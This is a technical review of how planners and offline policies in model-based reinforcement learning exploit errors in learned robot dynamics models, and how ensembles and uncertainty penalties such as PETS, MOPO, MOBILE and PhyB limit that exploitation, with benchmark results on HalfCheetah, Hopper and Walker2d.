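Model exploitation is easier to detect in a planner than in a trained policy. A researcher can take the action sequence that scored highest in the model, run it in the simulator, and compare the predicted reward with the real one. In such tests, planners exploit learned models, and an ensemble reduces the damage but does not always prevent it.

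### Four kinds of model in PETS

In 2018, Chua and colleagues compared four kinds of dynamics model inside their planner. A deterministic network (D) predicts a single next state, and a probabilistic network (P) predicts a mean and a variance. DE is an ensemble of five D networks, and PE is an ensemble of five P networks. The tasks were swinging up a pole on a cart (cartpole), reaching and pushing with a robot arm, and running with HalfCheetah. PE had the best final performance, followed by P, DE and D, except on cartpole, where PE was not the best.

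PETS with PE reached the final performance of PPO (proximal policy optimization), which trains a policy without a dynamics model, in fewer than 100 trials on all four tasks. On HalfCheetah, it needed 125 times fewer real steps than PPO and 8 times fewer than SAC. Before PETS, researchers had generally expected planning with neural-network models to learn quickly but end up performing worse than methods without a dynamics model.

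The ranking is limited evidence about exploitation, because much of the ensemble's benefit probably came from more accurate average predictions. A single probabilistic network did better than five deterministic ones, so predicting a variance helped at least as much as adding members. How the planner carried uncertainty forward also mattered less than the choice of model. The more elaborate methods brought only minor improvements over rolling the average prediction forward, which hides the members' disagreement from the planner.

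The PETS learning curves also plot the highest reward seen so far, averaged over ten runs. This number never falls, even when the planner ruins a trial by exploiting the model. Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, plotted average returns instead, which can make PETS look worse. They also trained their networks for 100 or more passes over the data after each episode, compared with five for PETS. With that change, a single network with no other safeguard worked almost as well as PETS in the early episodes. Part of the gap between one network and an ensemble of five may therefore have come from training the single network too little.

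### Predicted and real reward as the search continues

Boney and colleagues describe planning as an adversarial attack by the agent on its own model. They first demonstrate this on a simulated chemical reactor with three valves. They trained one recurrent network on about 500,000 recorded steps, then searched for valve settings that would raise production from 100 to 130 kmol per hour. They optimized a plan of 300 steps, or 30 hours, with 10,000 iterations of Adam, using gradients of the objective backpropagated through the model to every planned action. The resulting plan changed the valves abruptly. When the simulator ran it, the reactor departed from the prediction and exceeded its pressure limit. This happened with only three controls and plenty of data, but the model was not an ensemble.

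In a second test, they optimized plans for cartpole and HalfCheetah with models from five episodes of training, and tracked the predicted and real rewards as the search went on. On cartpole the two stayed close. On HalfCheetah, Adam easily found plans with high predicted rewards but poor real ones. The cross-entropy method, which PETS uses, produced a smaller but still noticeable gap. These models were probably single networks too, since the paper used a single network whenever it trained from scratch.

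In the best test of an ensemble, Boney and colleagues trained three PETS models for 300 episodes each on HalfCheetah, then stopped training and changed only the search method, keeping the same five ensemble members and the averaging over particles. Planning with the cross-entropy method gave an average return of 10,955, while planning with Adam failed completely because the chosen actions drove the simulator into unstable states. Some of PETS's robustness apparently comes from a search method that is too weak to find the model's worst errors.

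Their remedy was a penalty on unfamiliar plans. A *denoising autoencoder* is a network that learns to remove artificial noise from data, in this case from short stretches of recorded states and actions. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the best possible denoiser g satisfies

g(x) = x + σ² · ∇ log p(x),

where p is the density of the noisy data. It moves each input towards regions with more data. The planner then maximizes

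predicted return − α · sum of ‖g(x) − x‖² over the stretches x of the plan,

where α sets the strength of the penalty.

The size of the correction is an imperfect measure of unfamiliarity. Suppose the data contains steps with the left foot and steps with the right foot, in two equal clusters. Halfway between them the pulls cancel, so the denoiser changes nothing and the penalty is zero, although no recorded step looks like that. Boney, Kannala and Ilin (2019), in *Regularizing Model-Based Planning with Energy-Based Models*, therefore trained a network to output the energy, which is −log p(x) up to a constant and is high at such a midpoint. On the PETS ensembles, the average returns on HalfCheetah were as follows:

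| Search method | No penalty | Denoising penalty | Energy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy method | 10,955 ± 2,865 | 12,967 ± 3,216 | 13,052 ± 2,814 |
| Adam | failed | 12,796 ± 2,716 | – |

The penalty clearly rescues planning with Adam. The gain of about 2,000 with the cross-entropy method is weaker evidence, because it is smaller than the reported spread and comes from three models. Since the penalty depends on the data rather than on agreement among the ensemble members, it can still act when all five make the same error, if the plan is unfamiliar enough.

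Neither penalty helped on cartpole, reaching or pushing. Boney and colleagues attribute this to the small number of action dimensions, but they list seven for the two arm tasks and six for HalfCheetah. The rewards may be a better explanation. On the arm tasks the reward is the negative distance to a target, so the predicted reward can never exceed zero. In HalfCheetah the reward increases with speed, and a faulty model can predict any speed.

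The penalty has a drawback for an agent that can still collect new experience. Starting from scratch with a single network, the denoising version learned faster than PETS at first, but it stopped improving after about ten episodes and never reached the returns that PETS had after 300 episodes. Boney and colleagues attribute this partly to a lack of exploration, since the penalty discourages the robot from trying anything new.

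### An accurate model can still plan badly

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, found that checking a model's predictions on held-out data before planning with it can be misleading. Training maximizes the *likelihood* of the recorded next states, which is the probability the model assigns to them, while the planner maximizes reward. A model can get better at one and worse at the other, which they call *objective mismatch*.

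One study compared likelihood and reward for 1,000 cartpole models and 2,400 HalfCheetah models trained with PETS. On data from expert trajectories, higher likelihood tended to go with higher reward, though with a lot of scatter. On data spread over the whole range of states, there was no clear trend.

They also trained cartpole models on a fixed dataset, 50 of each of the four PETS kinds, and tested the planner after every pass over the data. The deterministic models never reached full performance, either singly or as ensembles. The probabilistic models did, but their reward later fell, for single networks and ensembles alike, while their error on held-out data was still slowly decreasing. Choosing the model with the lowest held-out error would therefore have meant training past the best one, and offline that error is often the only guide available.

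"Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning" includes an attack on a dynamics model. The experiment took one probabilistic network from the last trial of a PETS run on cartpole, with a reward of 176, and searched for changes to its output layer, about 1% of the parameters, that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98 over five trials, while the likelihood on held-out data rose slightly. The planned controls looked much as before, except for a peak at one moment.

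Lambert and colleagues attacked a single model, not an ensemble. Changing one member of a five-model ensemble in this way would presumably do less harm, because the other four would dilute its effect on the average, but they did not test this. An attacker could still create a shared error by changing all five in the same way. The attack also searched for a bad model, which ordinary training does not do. It shows that accurate models that produce poor plans exist very close to good ones, but not how often training produces such models.

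Lambert and colleagues tried to reduce the mismatch by giving training steps less weight the further they lay from an expert's trajectory. This improved cartpole performance with small datasets but made results more variable with larger ones, and training only on steps very close to the trajectory left the model too fragile for the planner. The method also requires an expert trajectory in advance, and someone who already has one might not need a planner.

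### Planners that add a learned value function

PETS ignores everything beyond its planning horizon. The TD-MPC family of planners looks only a few steps ahead and covers the rest with a learned value function V. It first compresses the robot's state into a shorter vector z, then scores a sequence of H actions by

r₀ + γ·r₁ + … + γ^(H−1)·r_(H−1) + γ^H · V(z_H),

where the rewards r and the final vector z_H are predictions. H is usually 3. As in MBPO, short rollouts do not correct errors in the learned value, and here the planner can search for final states that V overrates.

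*EfficientTDMPC* (Evers, 2026), a master's thesis at TU Delft, tested how much an ensemble protects such a planner. The method extends BMPC (Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control), a 2025 member of the family, by using four dynamics networks instead of one, and it keeps BMPC's two value networks. Evers took partly trained agents on four simulated tasks and planned from 512 stored states, once with a single dynamics network and a single value network, and once with the average over all eight combinations. Evers then ran the chosen actions in the real simulator for three steps and added the learned value of the final state.

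Plans made with a single value network were predicted to beat the policy's own action by a wide margin, but in the simulator they did much worse than predicted, and often worse than the policy's action. Planning with the average of the two networks gave smaller predicted gains, and more of them appeared in the simulator. This is good evidence that averaging reduces exploitation of errors specific to one network. The experiment cannot detect an overestimate that both networks share, because the simulator score also uses them to value the final state. If both overrate a crouching posture, a plan that ends in a crouch scores well in both the model and the simulator.

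*EfficientTDMPC* (Evers, Meo and colleagues, 2026), the paper on the same method, also reports that adding 2, 4 and 8 dynamics networks to BMPC raised the area under the learning curve by 10%, 22% and 33% on five tasks. The thesis had at first found no clear gain from the ensemble alone, then revised this in an appendix. Less exploitation is only one possible reason for the gain. The reward and value networks train on the predictions of every dynamics network, so they learn to cope with several kinds of prediction error, and this alone might speed up learning.

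The full method also changes how the planner uses V. The planner looks six steps ahead and averages six scores, one for each length from one to six steps, with V added at the last state each score covers. If V overrates only the state reached after the sixth step, by 30 points, the usual six-step score is 30 points too high, ignoring the discount, while the average is only 5 points too high. This guard needs no ensemble, but it fails if V overrates every state along the way.

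### Plans that the robot never carries out

BMPC trains its policy to imitate the planner. The stored plans go stale as the model improves, so BMPC regularly replans from old states and trains the policy on the new plans, a procedure called *reanalyze*. Evers and colleagues point out that the robot never carries out these new plans, so errors the plans exploit may go uncorrected. They describe two related methods, BOOM and TD-M(PC)², that instead keep the policy close to the actions the robot took. This helped a lot on tasks with many motors, but those actions also become outdated.

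EfficientTDMPC penalizes disagreement only when it plans during reanalyze. The score is the average of eight estimates minus β times their standard error, which is their standard deviation divided by √8. At the chosen β = 10, this subtracts about 3.5 standard deviations (λ ≈ 3.5 in the usual formula). Evers and colleagues acknowledge that the standard error is too small, since the eight estimates share networks and are not independent.

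Of the eight tasks tested, the penalty helped on those that can end early, for example when a humanoid falls, but not on the others, which included a humanoid crawling task. On the humanoid walking task, β = 10 was the best of five settings, and β = 30 was worse but still better than no penalty. A plausible reason for the difference between tasks is that overrating a risky move does much more harm when a fall ends the episode. The paper turns the penalty on or off according to whether a task can end early, and does not show that this rule works on other benchmarks.

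Also using the penalty while acting did not further improve results on four humanoid tasks. Evers explains that the robot collects the data that corrects model errors by trying to exploit those errors as it acts. Kurutach and colleagues saw something similar when a cautious stopping rule left their robot with a worse model.

Evers and colleagues also cut the number of sequences sampled per round during reanalyze from 512 to 64. Performance changed little, rising slightly on the humanoid tasks and falling slightly on the other benchmark. The thesis suggests that a weaker search exploits fewer errors, but it did not test this directly. For one round of independent candidates with normal errors, the bound on how much the highest-scoring sequence is overestimated would fall by only 18%, so the effect should be modest.

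### What replanning can correct

Most of these planners replan after every real step, which limits how much prediction error accumulates. Suppose that each predicted step adds an error of size e and that existing errors grow by 10% per step. After 30 steps of an *open-loop* plan, in which the robot carries out the whole sequence without checking the real state, the real state is about 164e away from the predicted one. With replanning, the error in the next state is only e. In the reactor experiment, the 300 steps ran open-loop, so nothing corrected the drift.

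Replanning corrects the starting state, but the prediction for the last step of each new 30-step plan is still off by 164e, and the planner chooses its first action partly based on that prediction. If the model wrongly predicts that a lunge leads to a fast run, the robot lunges, and it may already be falling by the time it observes the result.

Replanning can also give the search more chances to find errors in the model. Boney and colleagues note that the planner usually starts each search from the previous plan, so each action goes through more iterations than it would in a single open-loop search. When Adam failed on the PETS models, the planner was replanning at every step.

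Another drawback is that each plan fixes all its actions in advance. In the earlier example, the lunge that might tip the robot to either side scores low because a fixed plan cannot include a correction that depends on which way the robot tips. The real robot would see which way it was tipping and could correct itself, so averaging over ensemble members can make a replanning robot too cautious about uncertainty it could manage.

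Replanning cannot replace the new data that a robot uses to correct its model as it practises. Once deployed, an offline planner can observe the real state at each step, but its model stays the same. If the model overrates a lunge from a standing position, the planner will choose the lunge every time the robot stands there. The PETS models in the Adam test were also fixed, and only the search changed. But they had learned from data collected by earlier versions of the same planner, so their worst errors under the cross-entropy method had 300 episodes in which to show up. An offline planner has no such history when a different policy recorded its dataset.

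## Measurements: does disagreement track the errors a policy exploits?

In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Lu, Ball and colleagues used a simulator to compare ensemble penalties with the true prediction error, including in states absent from the recorded data. The best penalties ranked errors well on data from other policies. On simulated steps from policies that had exploited the model, these penalties ranked errors clearly less accurately on HalfCheetah and about as well as before on Hopper.

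### Six penalties, one ensemble

Lu and colleagues trained ensembles, normally of seven probabilistic networks, on the D4RL datasets for the two robots. From the same outputs they computed six penalties:

- *Max aleatoric*, MOPO's penalty, is the largest variance that any member predicts.
- *Max pairwise difference*, MOReL's measure, is the distance between the two mean predictions that lie furthest apart.
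- *Ensemble variance* is the average of the members' predicted variances plus the variance of their mean predictions.
- *Ensemble standard deviation* is the square root of the ensemble variance.
- *Log-likelihood variance* draws a next state from one member, computes how likely each member considers it (as a logarithm), and takes the variance of the results.
- *Leave-one-out divergence* measures how far one member's predicted distribution is from the combined distribution of the others.

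For the three members that predict speeds of 1, 2 and 3, each with a variance of 0.5, max aleatoric is 0.5, max pairwise difference is 2, and the ensemble variance is 0.5 + 0.67 = 1.17. The ensemble standard deviation, about 1.08, therefore mixes disagreement with the noise that each member predicts.

In the *transfer* test, Lu and colleagues trained an ensemble on one dataset and measured its errors on the other datasets for the same robot, which different policies had generated. Their *replay* test is closer to what goes wrong in offline learning:

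1. Train policies inside the model for 500 iterations, starting from four random seeds, with no penalty.
2. Compare each policy's predicted return with its real return, and keep the five policies that the model overrated most.
3. Run these five policies in the model and record all six penalties at every step.
4. Load each simulated state and action into the real simulator, and measure the squared difference between the next state it produces and the one the model predicted.

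The simulator restarts from the model's own state at each step, so the test measures the error of a single prediction, without the drift that built up before it. A penalty on each step is supposed to cover this error. Lu and colleagues had to clip some states that were too extreme for the simulator to handle, so the measurements are least exact for the most extreme predictions.

### How well the penalties ranked the errors

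The table gives the rank correlation between each penalty and the true error. The correlation is 1 if the penalty ranks the steps in the same order as the true error and 0 if the two are unrelated.

| Penalty | HalfCheetah, transfer | HalfCheetah, replay | Hopper, transfer | Hopper, replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max aleatoric | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Max pairwise difference | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
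| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Ensemble variance | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Log-likelihood variance | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Leave-one-out divergence | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The two penalties at the bottom of the table are nearly useless on HalfCheetah. Lu and colleagues suspect that they depend too much on the exact shape of each member's predicted distribution. The other four perform similarly, and the rank correlation of each falls by about 0.2 on HalfCheetah between the transfer test and the replay test. Lu and colleagues conclude that researchers need better penalties for the errors that arise in offline training. They do not explain why Hopper showed no such drop. Part of the HalfCheetah drop could come from the data, since a rank correlation also falls when the errors in a sample are more similar in size.

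To see what a drop from 0.82 to 0.61 might cost, consider again a thousand candidates that are all worth 0. Suppose each candidate's overestimate and its disagreement are normally distributed with correlation ρ, both measured in standard deviations from their averages. An optimizer that picks the highest penalized score ends up with an average overestimate of

3.24 · (1 − λρ) / √(1 + λ² − 2λρ).

At ρ = 0.82, a λ of 1.22 reduces the overestimate to zero. If ρ is really 0.61, the same λ leaves an overestimate of 0.83, compared with 3.24 without a penalty, so it would still remove three quarters of the overestimate. This estimate is optimistic because the measured linear correlations were lower than the rank correlations (0.64 and 0.52 for the ensemble standard deviation on HalfCheetah). It also assumes that the errors keep the same relationship to disagreement in the candidates the optimizer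 ranks highest.

### Error spikes and distance from the data

Lu and colleagues found that errors within a single rollout come in spikes. The model makes a few bad predictions, then often returns to accurate ones. They therefore also tested how well each penalty detected these spikes, counting a step as a spike if its error was among the largest 10%, 5% or 1%.

For the largest 1%, the ensemble standard deviation had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.93, meaning a randomly chosen spike had a higher penalty than a randomly chosen ordinary step 93% of the time. Even with this AUC, an alarm that caught 90% of the spikes would also go off at 21% of the ordinary steps, if penalties were normally distributed with the same spread for both. In 1,000 steps with ten spikes, it would catch nine, miss one and raise about 208 false alarms. The average precision, which measures how many alarms are genuine,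 was 0.25. Guessing would give about 0.01, so the penalty carries a lot of information, but an optimizer can exploit even a single spike that the alarm misses.

The penalties were worse at identifying steps far from the data than steps with large errors. Lu and colleagues measured distance from the data as the distance from a simulated state-action pair to the nearest recorded pair. The AUC of the ensemble standard deviation was 0.79 for the most distant 10% of steps, against 0.90 for the largest 10% of errors. The ensemble members' predictions can therefore agree closely at points that resemble nothing in the dataset. The gap narrows for the most distant 1% of steps, where the AUC was 0.90. These results only partly support the usual expectation, stated in *UNIQ*, that disagreement is low on familiar inputs and high on unfamiliar ones.

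One cause may be *feature collapse*, in which a network gives two very different inputs almost the same internal representation. All the ensemble members might then treat a strange posture as a familiar one. This would cause a shared error if the robot behaves differently in that posture, and would be harmless if it doesn't. In one Hopper rollout, Lu and colleagues show a stretch where the simulated steps closely resembled the data but the predictions were wrong, and another where the steps were far from the data but the predictions were accurate.

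They see an advantage in this, because a policy can learn from accurate simulated steps that go beyond the recorded behaviour, whereas methods like CQL discourage unrecorded actions even where the predictions are accurate. But certainty far from the data is useful only when it is justified, and agreement among the ensemble members doesn't show whether it is.

### More members and longer rollouts

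MOPO's maximum, like MOReL's largest gap, changes as the ensemble grows, so a λ chosen for seven members may be wrong for twelve. The ensemble standard deviation and variance changed much less. Lu and colleagues also note that MOPO's code computes the penalty from all seven members, although only the best five generate the simulated steps.

Adding ensemble members did not reliably make a penalty more accurate. The best number depended on the robot, the dataset and the penalty, and adding members sometimes raised the rank correlation but lowered the linear correlation. A plausible explanation is that the members share errors. If the main problem were instead a noisy estimate of the spread from only seven members, accuracy should have improved steadily as members were added.

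Over 30,000 simulated rollouts per dataset, the median error increased with the number of steps on every dataset except HalfCheetah medium-expert. Individual rollouts recovered from error spikes, however, so Lu and colleagues argue for penalizing the bad steps and continuing, instead of stopping as MOReL does. They trained policies with the ensemble standard deviation as the penalty, 20-step rollouts and an automatically adjusted λ. With one setting for all 12 walker datasets, the average score was 49.0, compared with 34.2 for their MOPO runs, which used settings chosen for each dataset.

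An automated search over the penalty type, λ, rollout length and number of members raised the average to 65.2. The settings it found included rollouts of 37 steps or more for six of the 12 datasets, and values of λ as high as 39. Like MOPO's own tuning, the search needed scores from the simulator. It also changed several settings at once, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from a more accurate penalty.

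The search gave one strong hint that ranking errors correctly is not enough. The ensemble variance never performed well on Hopper but gave large gains on HalfCheetah. Yet its rank correlations were almost the same as those of the standard deviation. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so a step with ten times the standard deviation gets a hundred times the penalty. How steeply the penalty rises may matter as much as whether it ranks the steps correctly.

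### What the replay test leaves out

The five policies in the replay test were trained without the penalty. They found steps that the model overrated, and the members also disagreed on many of those steps. Training with the penalty favors steps that the model overrates but on which the members agree.

In the example of the thousand candidates, with ρ = 0.82 and no penalty, the winning candidate is overrated by 3.24 standard deviations and its disagreement is 2.7 standard deviations above average. To anyone who inspected that winner, disagreement would look like an excellent warning. At λ = 1, the winner is still overrated by about 1 standard deviation, but its disagreement is about 1 standard deviation below average. The difference comes only from the optimizer's objective, since the ensemble and the correlation over all candidates are the same in both cases.

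A correlation over all the steps of a rollout has a related weakness. The penalty may work well on most steps, while the policy gets most of its false reward from a few others. If the penalty missed ten error spikes in 10,000 steps, the correlation would hardly change, but those ten steps could determine which policy the optimizer selects.

Squared error in the next state includes every joint angle and speed, but only errors that change the return matter in MOPO's proof. A penalty could therefore rank the squared errors perfectly and still miss a small error that makes the robot fall. The tests also covered two simulated robots without randomness in their dynamics, so they don't show how well the penalties separate lack of data from noise.

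### Is the penalty the right size?

Multiplying every penalty by 0.01 would leave all of these correlations unchanged, but the guarantee of Yu and colleagues would no longer hold unless λ were raised to compensate.

*Deep Autoregressive Density Nets vs Neural Ensembles for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl, 2024) measured *calibration* on Hopper, meaning whether the predicted uncertainty had the right size. It compared an ensemble with two single networks, an ordinary probabilistic network and an *autoregressive* one. The autoregressive network predicts the numbers in the next state one at a time and uses each as an input for the next, so it can learn that quantities such as an angle and its speed constrain each other.

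For each recorded outcome held back from training, they computed the share of the predicted distribution that lay below it. If the predicted distributions are right, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Their measure is the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the shares and that of a uniform distribution, so 0 is perfect. On hopper-medium, the gap was 0.056 for the autoregressive network, 0.117 for the ordinary network and 0.233 for the ensemble.

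The ensemble did worst because it was too uncertain, with most outcomes falling close to the middle of its predictions. Benechehab and colleagues suggest that each member's variance already matched its error, and that adding the variance between members made the total too large. In the example with speeds of 1, 2 and 3, if 0.5 is the right variance, the ensemble's variance of 1.17 is more than twice that.

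They then trained policies on each model with MOPO's algorithm, using each single network's own predicted standard deviation as its penalty and the best of three penalties for the ensemble.

| Hopper dataset | Autoregressive network | Ordinary network | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 31.3 | 17.5 | 32.0 |
| Medium | 67.0 | 33.1 | 14.1 |
| Medium-replay | 70.6 | 33.2 | 29.0 |
| Medium-expert | 64.2 | – | 32.1 |

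A score of about 30 means the robot just stands up, and the autoregressive network was the only model that regularly produced policies that did more. It is a single model rather than an ensemble, so a learned variance alone can apparently work as a guard, at least in a simulator without noise. But each score averages only three runs, and the autoregressive network's 90% confidence interval was about ±20 on two of the datasets. Benechehab and colleagues also kept the best policy from each run, judged by its real return. Other ensemble methods have scored far higher on the same robot, including 95.4 for MOReL on hopper-medium, so the comparison doesn't show that ensembles are a poor choice in general.

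On hopper-medium, ranking the models by one-step calibration gave the same order as ranking them by their policies' scores. The comparison seems to cover only three kinds of model, so the rankings would match by chance one time in six. Accuracy over longer rollouts was a worse guide to policy scores. Ten steps ahead on the random dataset, the autoregressive network explained 50% of the variation in the real states and the ensemble explained 94%, but their policies scored about the same. Benechehab and colleagues suggest that one-step errors matter most because the policy learner trains on single steps.

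### Calibration along a rollout

On the four-legged robot, *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* found the opposite problem, a spread that was too small. It used ten recorded 20-second episodes, which provide 20 non-overlapping stretches of 400 steps. If errors are normally distributed and the spread is the right size, 68% of them should be smaller than one standard deviation, but only 4.6% were for the released model at 100 steps. If all the errors followed one normal distribution, that share would mean they were about 17 times too large for the spread.

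Much of the shortfall arises because the released code feeds the average prediction back to every member. Suppose each of five members adds the same error at every step, and the five errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1. With the released code, the members differ by about 1 at step 100, as they did at step 1. Their average has a typical error of 0.45 per step, so by step 100 it is off by about 45. If each member instead continues from its own predictions, the members differ by about 100 at that step, which is more than the error in their average.

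Choosing a random member at every step gives an intermediate spread of about 10 at step 100, because the constant errors partly cancel. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) makes the general point that keeping one model for a whole episode preserves the dependence between steps, while drawing a new one at each step does not. The spread at step 100 therefore depends on the simulation procedure as well as on what the members have learned.

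When *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* let each member follow its own predictions, coverage rose from 4.6% to 33%. By the same rough calculation, the errors were still more than twice as large as the ensemble's disagreement implied. The ensemble's design may explain part of the remaining gap. The five members share one recurrent network that processes the robot's history, and they differ only in what they do with its output. If the shared network discards information, none of the members can use it, and their disagreement will not reflect its absence.

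The members' predicted variances could not fill the gap either. The loss compares the true value y with a random draw μ + σz from the member's prediction, where z is standard normal. Its average is

(μ − y)² + σ²,

which is lowest at σ = 0, so training pushes the predicted noise towards zero even if the real robot is noisy. PETS avoids this because its loss makes a variance that is too small expensive. The difference in loss may also be part of the reason why Benechehab and colleagues found an ensemble that was too uncertain, although they also studied a different robot and looked at the total variance instead of the spread alone.

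The spread ranked errors much better than it matched their size. The correlation between spread and error was 0.90 at 100 steps. Errors usually grow along a rollout, so the step number alone would rank them to some extent, but the spread ranked them better. These results come from recorded episodes, some of which the released model may have trained on, and the study trained no policy. The 0.90 is therefore more comparable to the transfer test of Lu and colleagues than to their replay test.

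### Disagreement about value

MOBILE (Model-Bellman Inconsistency Penalized Offline Policy Optimization) measures disagreement in the quantity that the policy actually maximizes. Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Bellman Inconsistency for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that penalties on next-state predictions, like MOPO's, only loosely bound the error that matters, which is the error in the training target of the Q-function. In MOBILE, each member i predicts next states for the same state and action and computes its own target,

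yᵢ = r + γ · average of Q(s′, a′) over next states s′ from member i,

where the policy chooses a′. The penalty is proportional to the standard deviation of the yᵢ.

Suppose the five members' predictions of the robot's posture differ by only a few millimetres, but one member predicts that the robot is just past the point of falling. If the upright postures have a value of 50 and the falling one has a value of 5, the targets have a standard deviation of about 18 at γ = 0.99, and the action gets a large penalty. If the members disagree by ten centimetres about the position of an arm that has no effect on walking, the penalty is close to zero. A penalty based on next-state disagreement would wrongly be larger in the second case.

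Sun and colleagues report that their measure was significantly closer to the true target error than the alternatives they compared, and that MOBILE beat earlier methods on most D4RL tasks. The measure could still be too small, and it depends on the Q-function. If the Q-function values the fifth posture as though it didn't lead to a fall, all five targets agree and the penalty disappears. The penalty also disappears if all five members wrongly predict an upright robot.

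*Deterministic Uncertainty Propagation for Improved Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that sampling a feasible number of next states gives a poor estimate of the target's mean and variance. Suppose all ensemble members predict the same distribution over next states, and the values of those states have a standard deviation of 10. With ten samples each, the members' average values would still differ by about 3, and the method would penalize the policy for disagreement that doesn't exist.

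*VIPO* goes further and calls heuristic uncertainty estimates potentially unreliable. It trains the dynamics model with an added penalty on differences between values learned directly from the data and values computed through the model. The penalty brings in information from outside the ensemble, but only about recorded behaviour, so the model can still be wrong about actions that the data doesn't contain.

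### Policies trained against the pessimism

In *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026) come closer to the condition missing from the replay test, because they check a policy trained against an ensemble's pessimism. Their method, PhyB, draws ten dynamics models from a larger pool. For each state and action, it computes the value of the next state under each model, keeps the five lowest values, and averages them with the most weight on the lowest. This average goes into the Q-function's training target, so the policy gains nothing from a step that has a high value only under the most optimistic models.

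On HalfCheetah, the return that PhyB predicted stayed close to the real return and consistently below it throughout training. This is stronger evidence than a correlation measured on unpenalized policies, because the optimizer could have pushed the prediction above the real return. But comparing total returns can miss errors that cancel. If pessimism lowers the predicted reward by 0.1 on each of 100 ordinary steps, the predicted return is still 2 below the real one when the model overestimates the reward for a single lunge by 8.

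Lin and colleagues also tracked the spread of the kept models' predictions during training and found that the Q-value dropped when the spread spiked. They take this as a sign that the method penalizes uncertain actions. The result largely follows from the design, because an average of the lowest estimates tends to fall when the estimates spread out. It shows that the method is pessimistic where the models disagree, but not whether that is where their predictions are wrong.

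Lin and colleagues' proof that the predicted return is a lower bound assumes that the real dynamics are very likely to be among the sampled models. They consider this easy to satisfy with enough data and a large pool, but the assumption fails if the models share an error. On medium-expert data, the scores were highest when PhyB drew only five models and kept them all. When it drew twelve and kept the lowest five, the HalfCheetah score fell from 113.9 to 106.4, so extra pessimism did more harm than good on these datasets. Such data covers good behaviour well, so it is only a mild test of a guard against exploitation.

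Kidambi and colleagues' earlier comparison of predicted and real returns for MOReL covers only totals, as PhyB's does. Replaying the model-generated steps of penalized policies in the simulator, as Lu and colleagues did for unpenalized ones, would show how large the remaining errors are and whether the ensemble members agree on them.

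## Ablations: removing the penalty, the model errors or the short rollouts

An ablation changes only one part of an algorithm, so it can show what that part contributes to the policy's score. Removing the uncertainty penalty usually lowers the score, which is consistent with the penalty keeping the policy away from the model's errors. But removing those errors can also lower the score, which suggests that the penalty often serves another purpose.

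### MOPO with and without its penalty

Yu and colleagues compared MOPO's usual penalty, which comes from the variances that the ensemble members predict, with three alternatives. The first is a disagreement penalty, the distance from the ensemble's average prediction to the member's prediction furthest from it. The second is a true-error penalty, the distance between the predicted next state and the real one, taken from the simulator. The third is no penalty. They also ran MBPO, which has no penalty, with an ensemble and with a single model.

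Two of the tasks use D4RL datasets. The other two are HalfCheetah's jumping task and a similar one in which the four-legged Ant must run at a 30-degree angle, although the robots in its dataset ran straight ahead. The table gives average returns, rather than D4RL scores, and their standard deviation between runs.

| Version | HalfCheetah, medium-replay | Walker2d, medium-replay | HalfCheetah, jumping | Ant, at an angle |
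|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO, learned variance | 6,406 ± 35 | 1,916 ± 611 | 4,017 ± 144 | 2,531 ± 137 |
| MOPO, disagreement | 6,449 ± 115 | 1,924 ± 752 | 3,577 ± 461 | 2,256 ± 288 |
| MOPO, true error | 6,984 ± 148 | – | 3,819 ± 136 | – |
| MOPO, no penalty | 6,409 ± 429 | 1,421 ± 359 | −981 ± 5,625 | 19 ± 49 |
| MBPO, ensemble | 5,598 ± 1,285 | 1,022 ± 586 | 2,971 ± 1,262 | 14 ± 65 |
| MBPO, single model | 2,247 ± 581 | 500 ± 34 | −69 ± 1,936 | −720 ± 728 |

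The penalty mattered most on the tasks with changed rewards. Without it, the return on Ant fell from 2,531 to 19, and returns on the jumping task varied widely, with a standard deviation of 5,625. The evidence from the two D4RL datasets is weaker. Yu and colleagues conclude that both practical penalties did significantly better than none, but on HalfCheetah's medium-replay data the return was almost the same without a penalty. On Walker2d, the gain of about 500 was smaller than the spread between MOPO's runs.

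Replacing the learned variance with the true error raised the return by 9% on HalfCheetah's medium-replay data and lowered it by 5% on the jumping task. Yu and colleagues take the small gap as a sign that their uncertainty estimate works well. It could also mean that a penalty can help without tracking the error closely. Later measurements by Lu and colleagues favour this explanation, since MOPO's penalty tracked the true error only loosely on HalfCheetah's replay test.

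The ensemble also helped without any penalty. On HalfCheetah's medium-replay data, MBPO scored 2,247 with one model and 5,598 with an ensemble. Drawing each simulated step from a random member apparently gives some protection, as Kurutach and colleagues found for a robot that could still collect real data.

Across the 12 D4RL walker datasets, MOPO averaged 36.7 and MBPO averaged 23.5. MOPO scored higher on every dataset except hopper-medium-expert, where it scored 23.7 and MBPO scored 56.0. The penalty did not extend the range of what the model could predict. When Yu and colleagues changed Ant's target running direction from 30 degrees to 45, MOPO came close to the best recorded episode, but it failed at 60 and 90 degrees.

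### A perfect model without a penalty

If unpenalized policies fail because the model is wrong, they should succeed with a perfect model. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* by replacing the learned model with the simulator and keeping the rest of the standard procedure, including its short rollouts from recorded states. A perfect model has no uncertainty, so every penalty that measures model uncertainty becomes zero, and MOPO and MOBILE become the same algorithm. The table shows MOBILE's scores with the learned model and its usual penalty, then with perfect dynamics.

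| Dataset | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 74.6 → 72.2 | 106.6 → 17.2 | 87.7 → 7.2 |
| Medium-replay | 71.7 → 72.2 | 103.9 → 71.5 | 89.9 → 7.9 |
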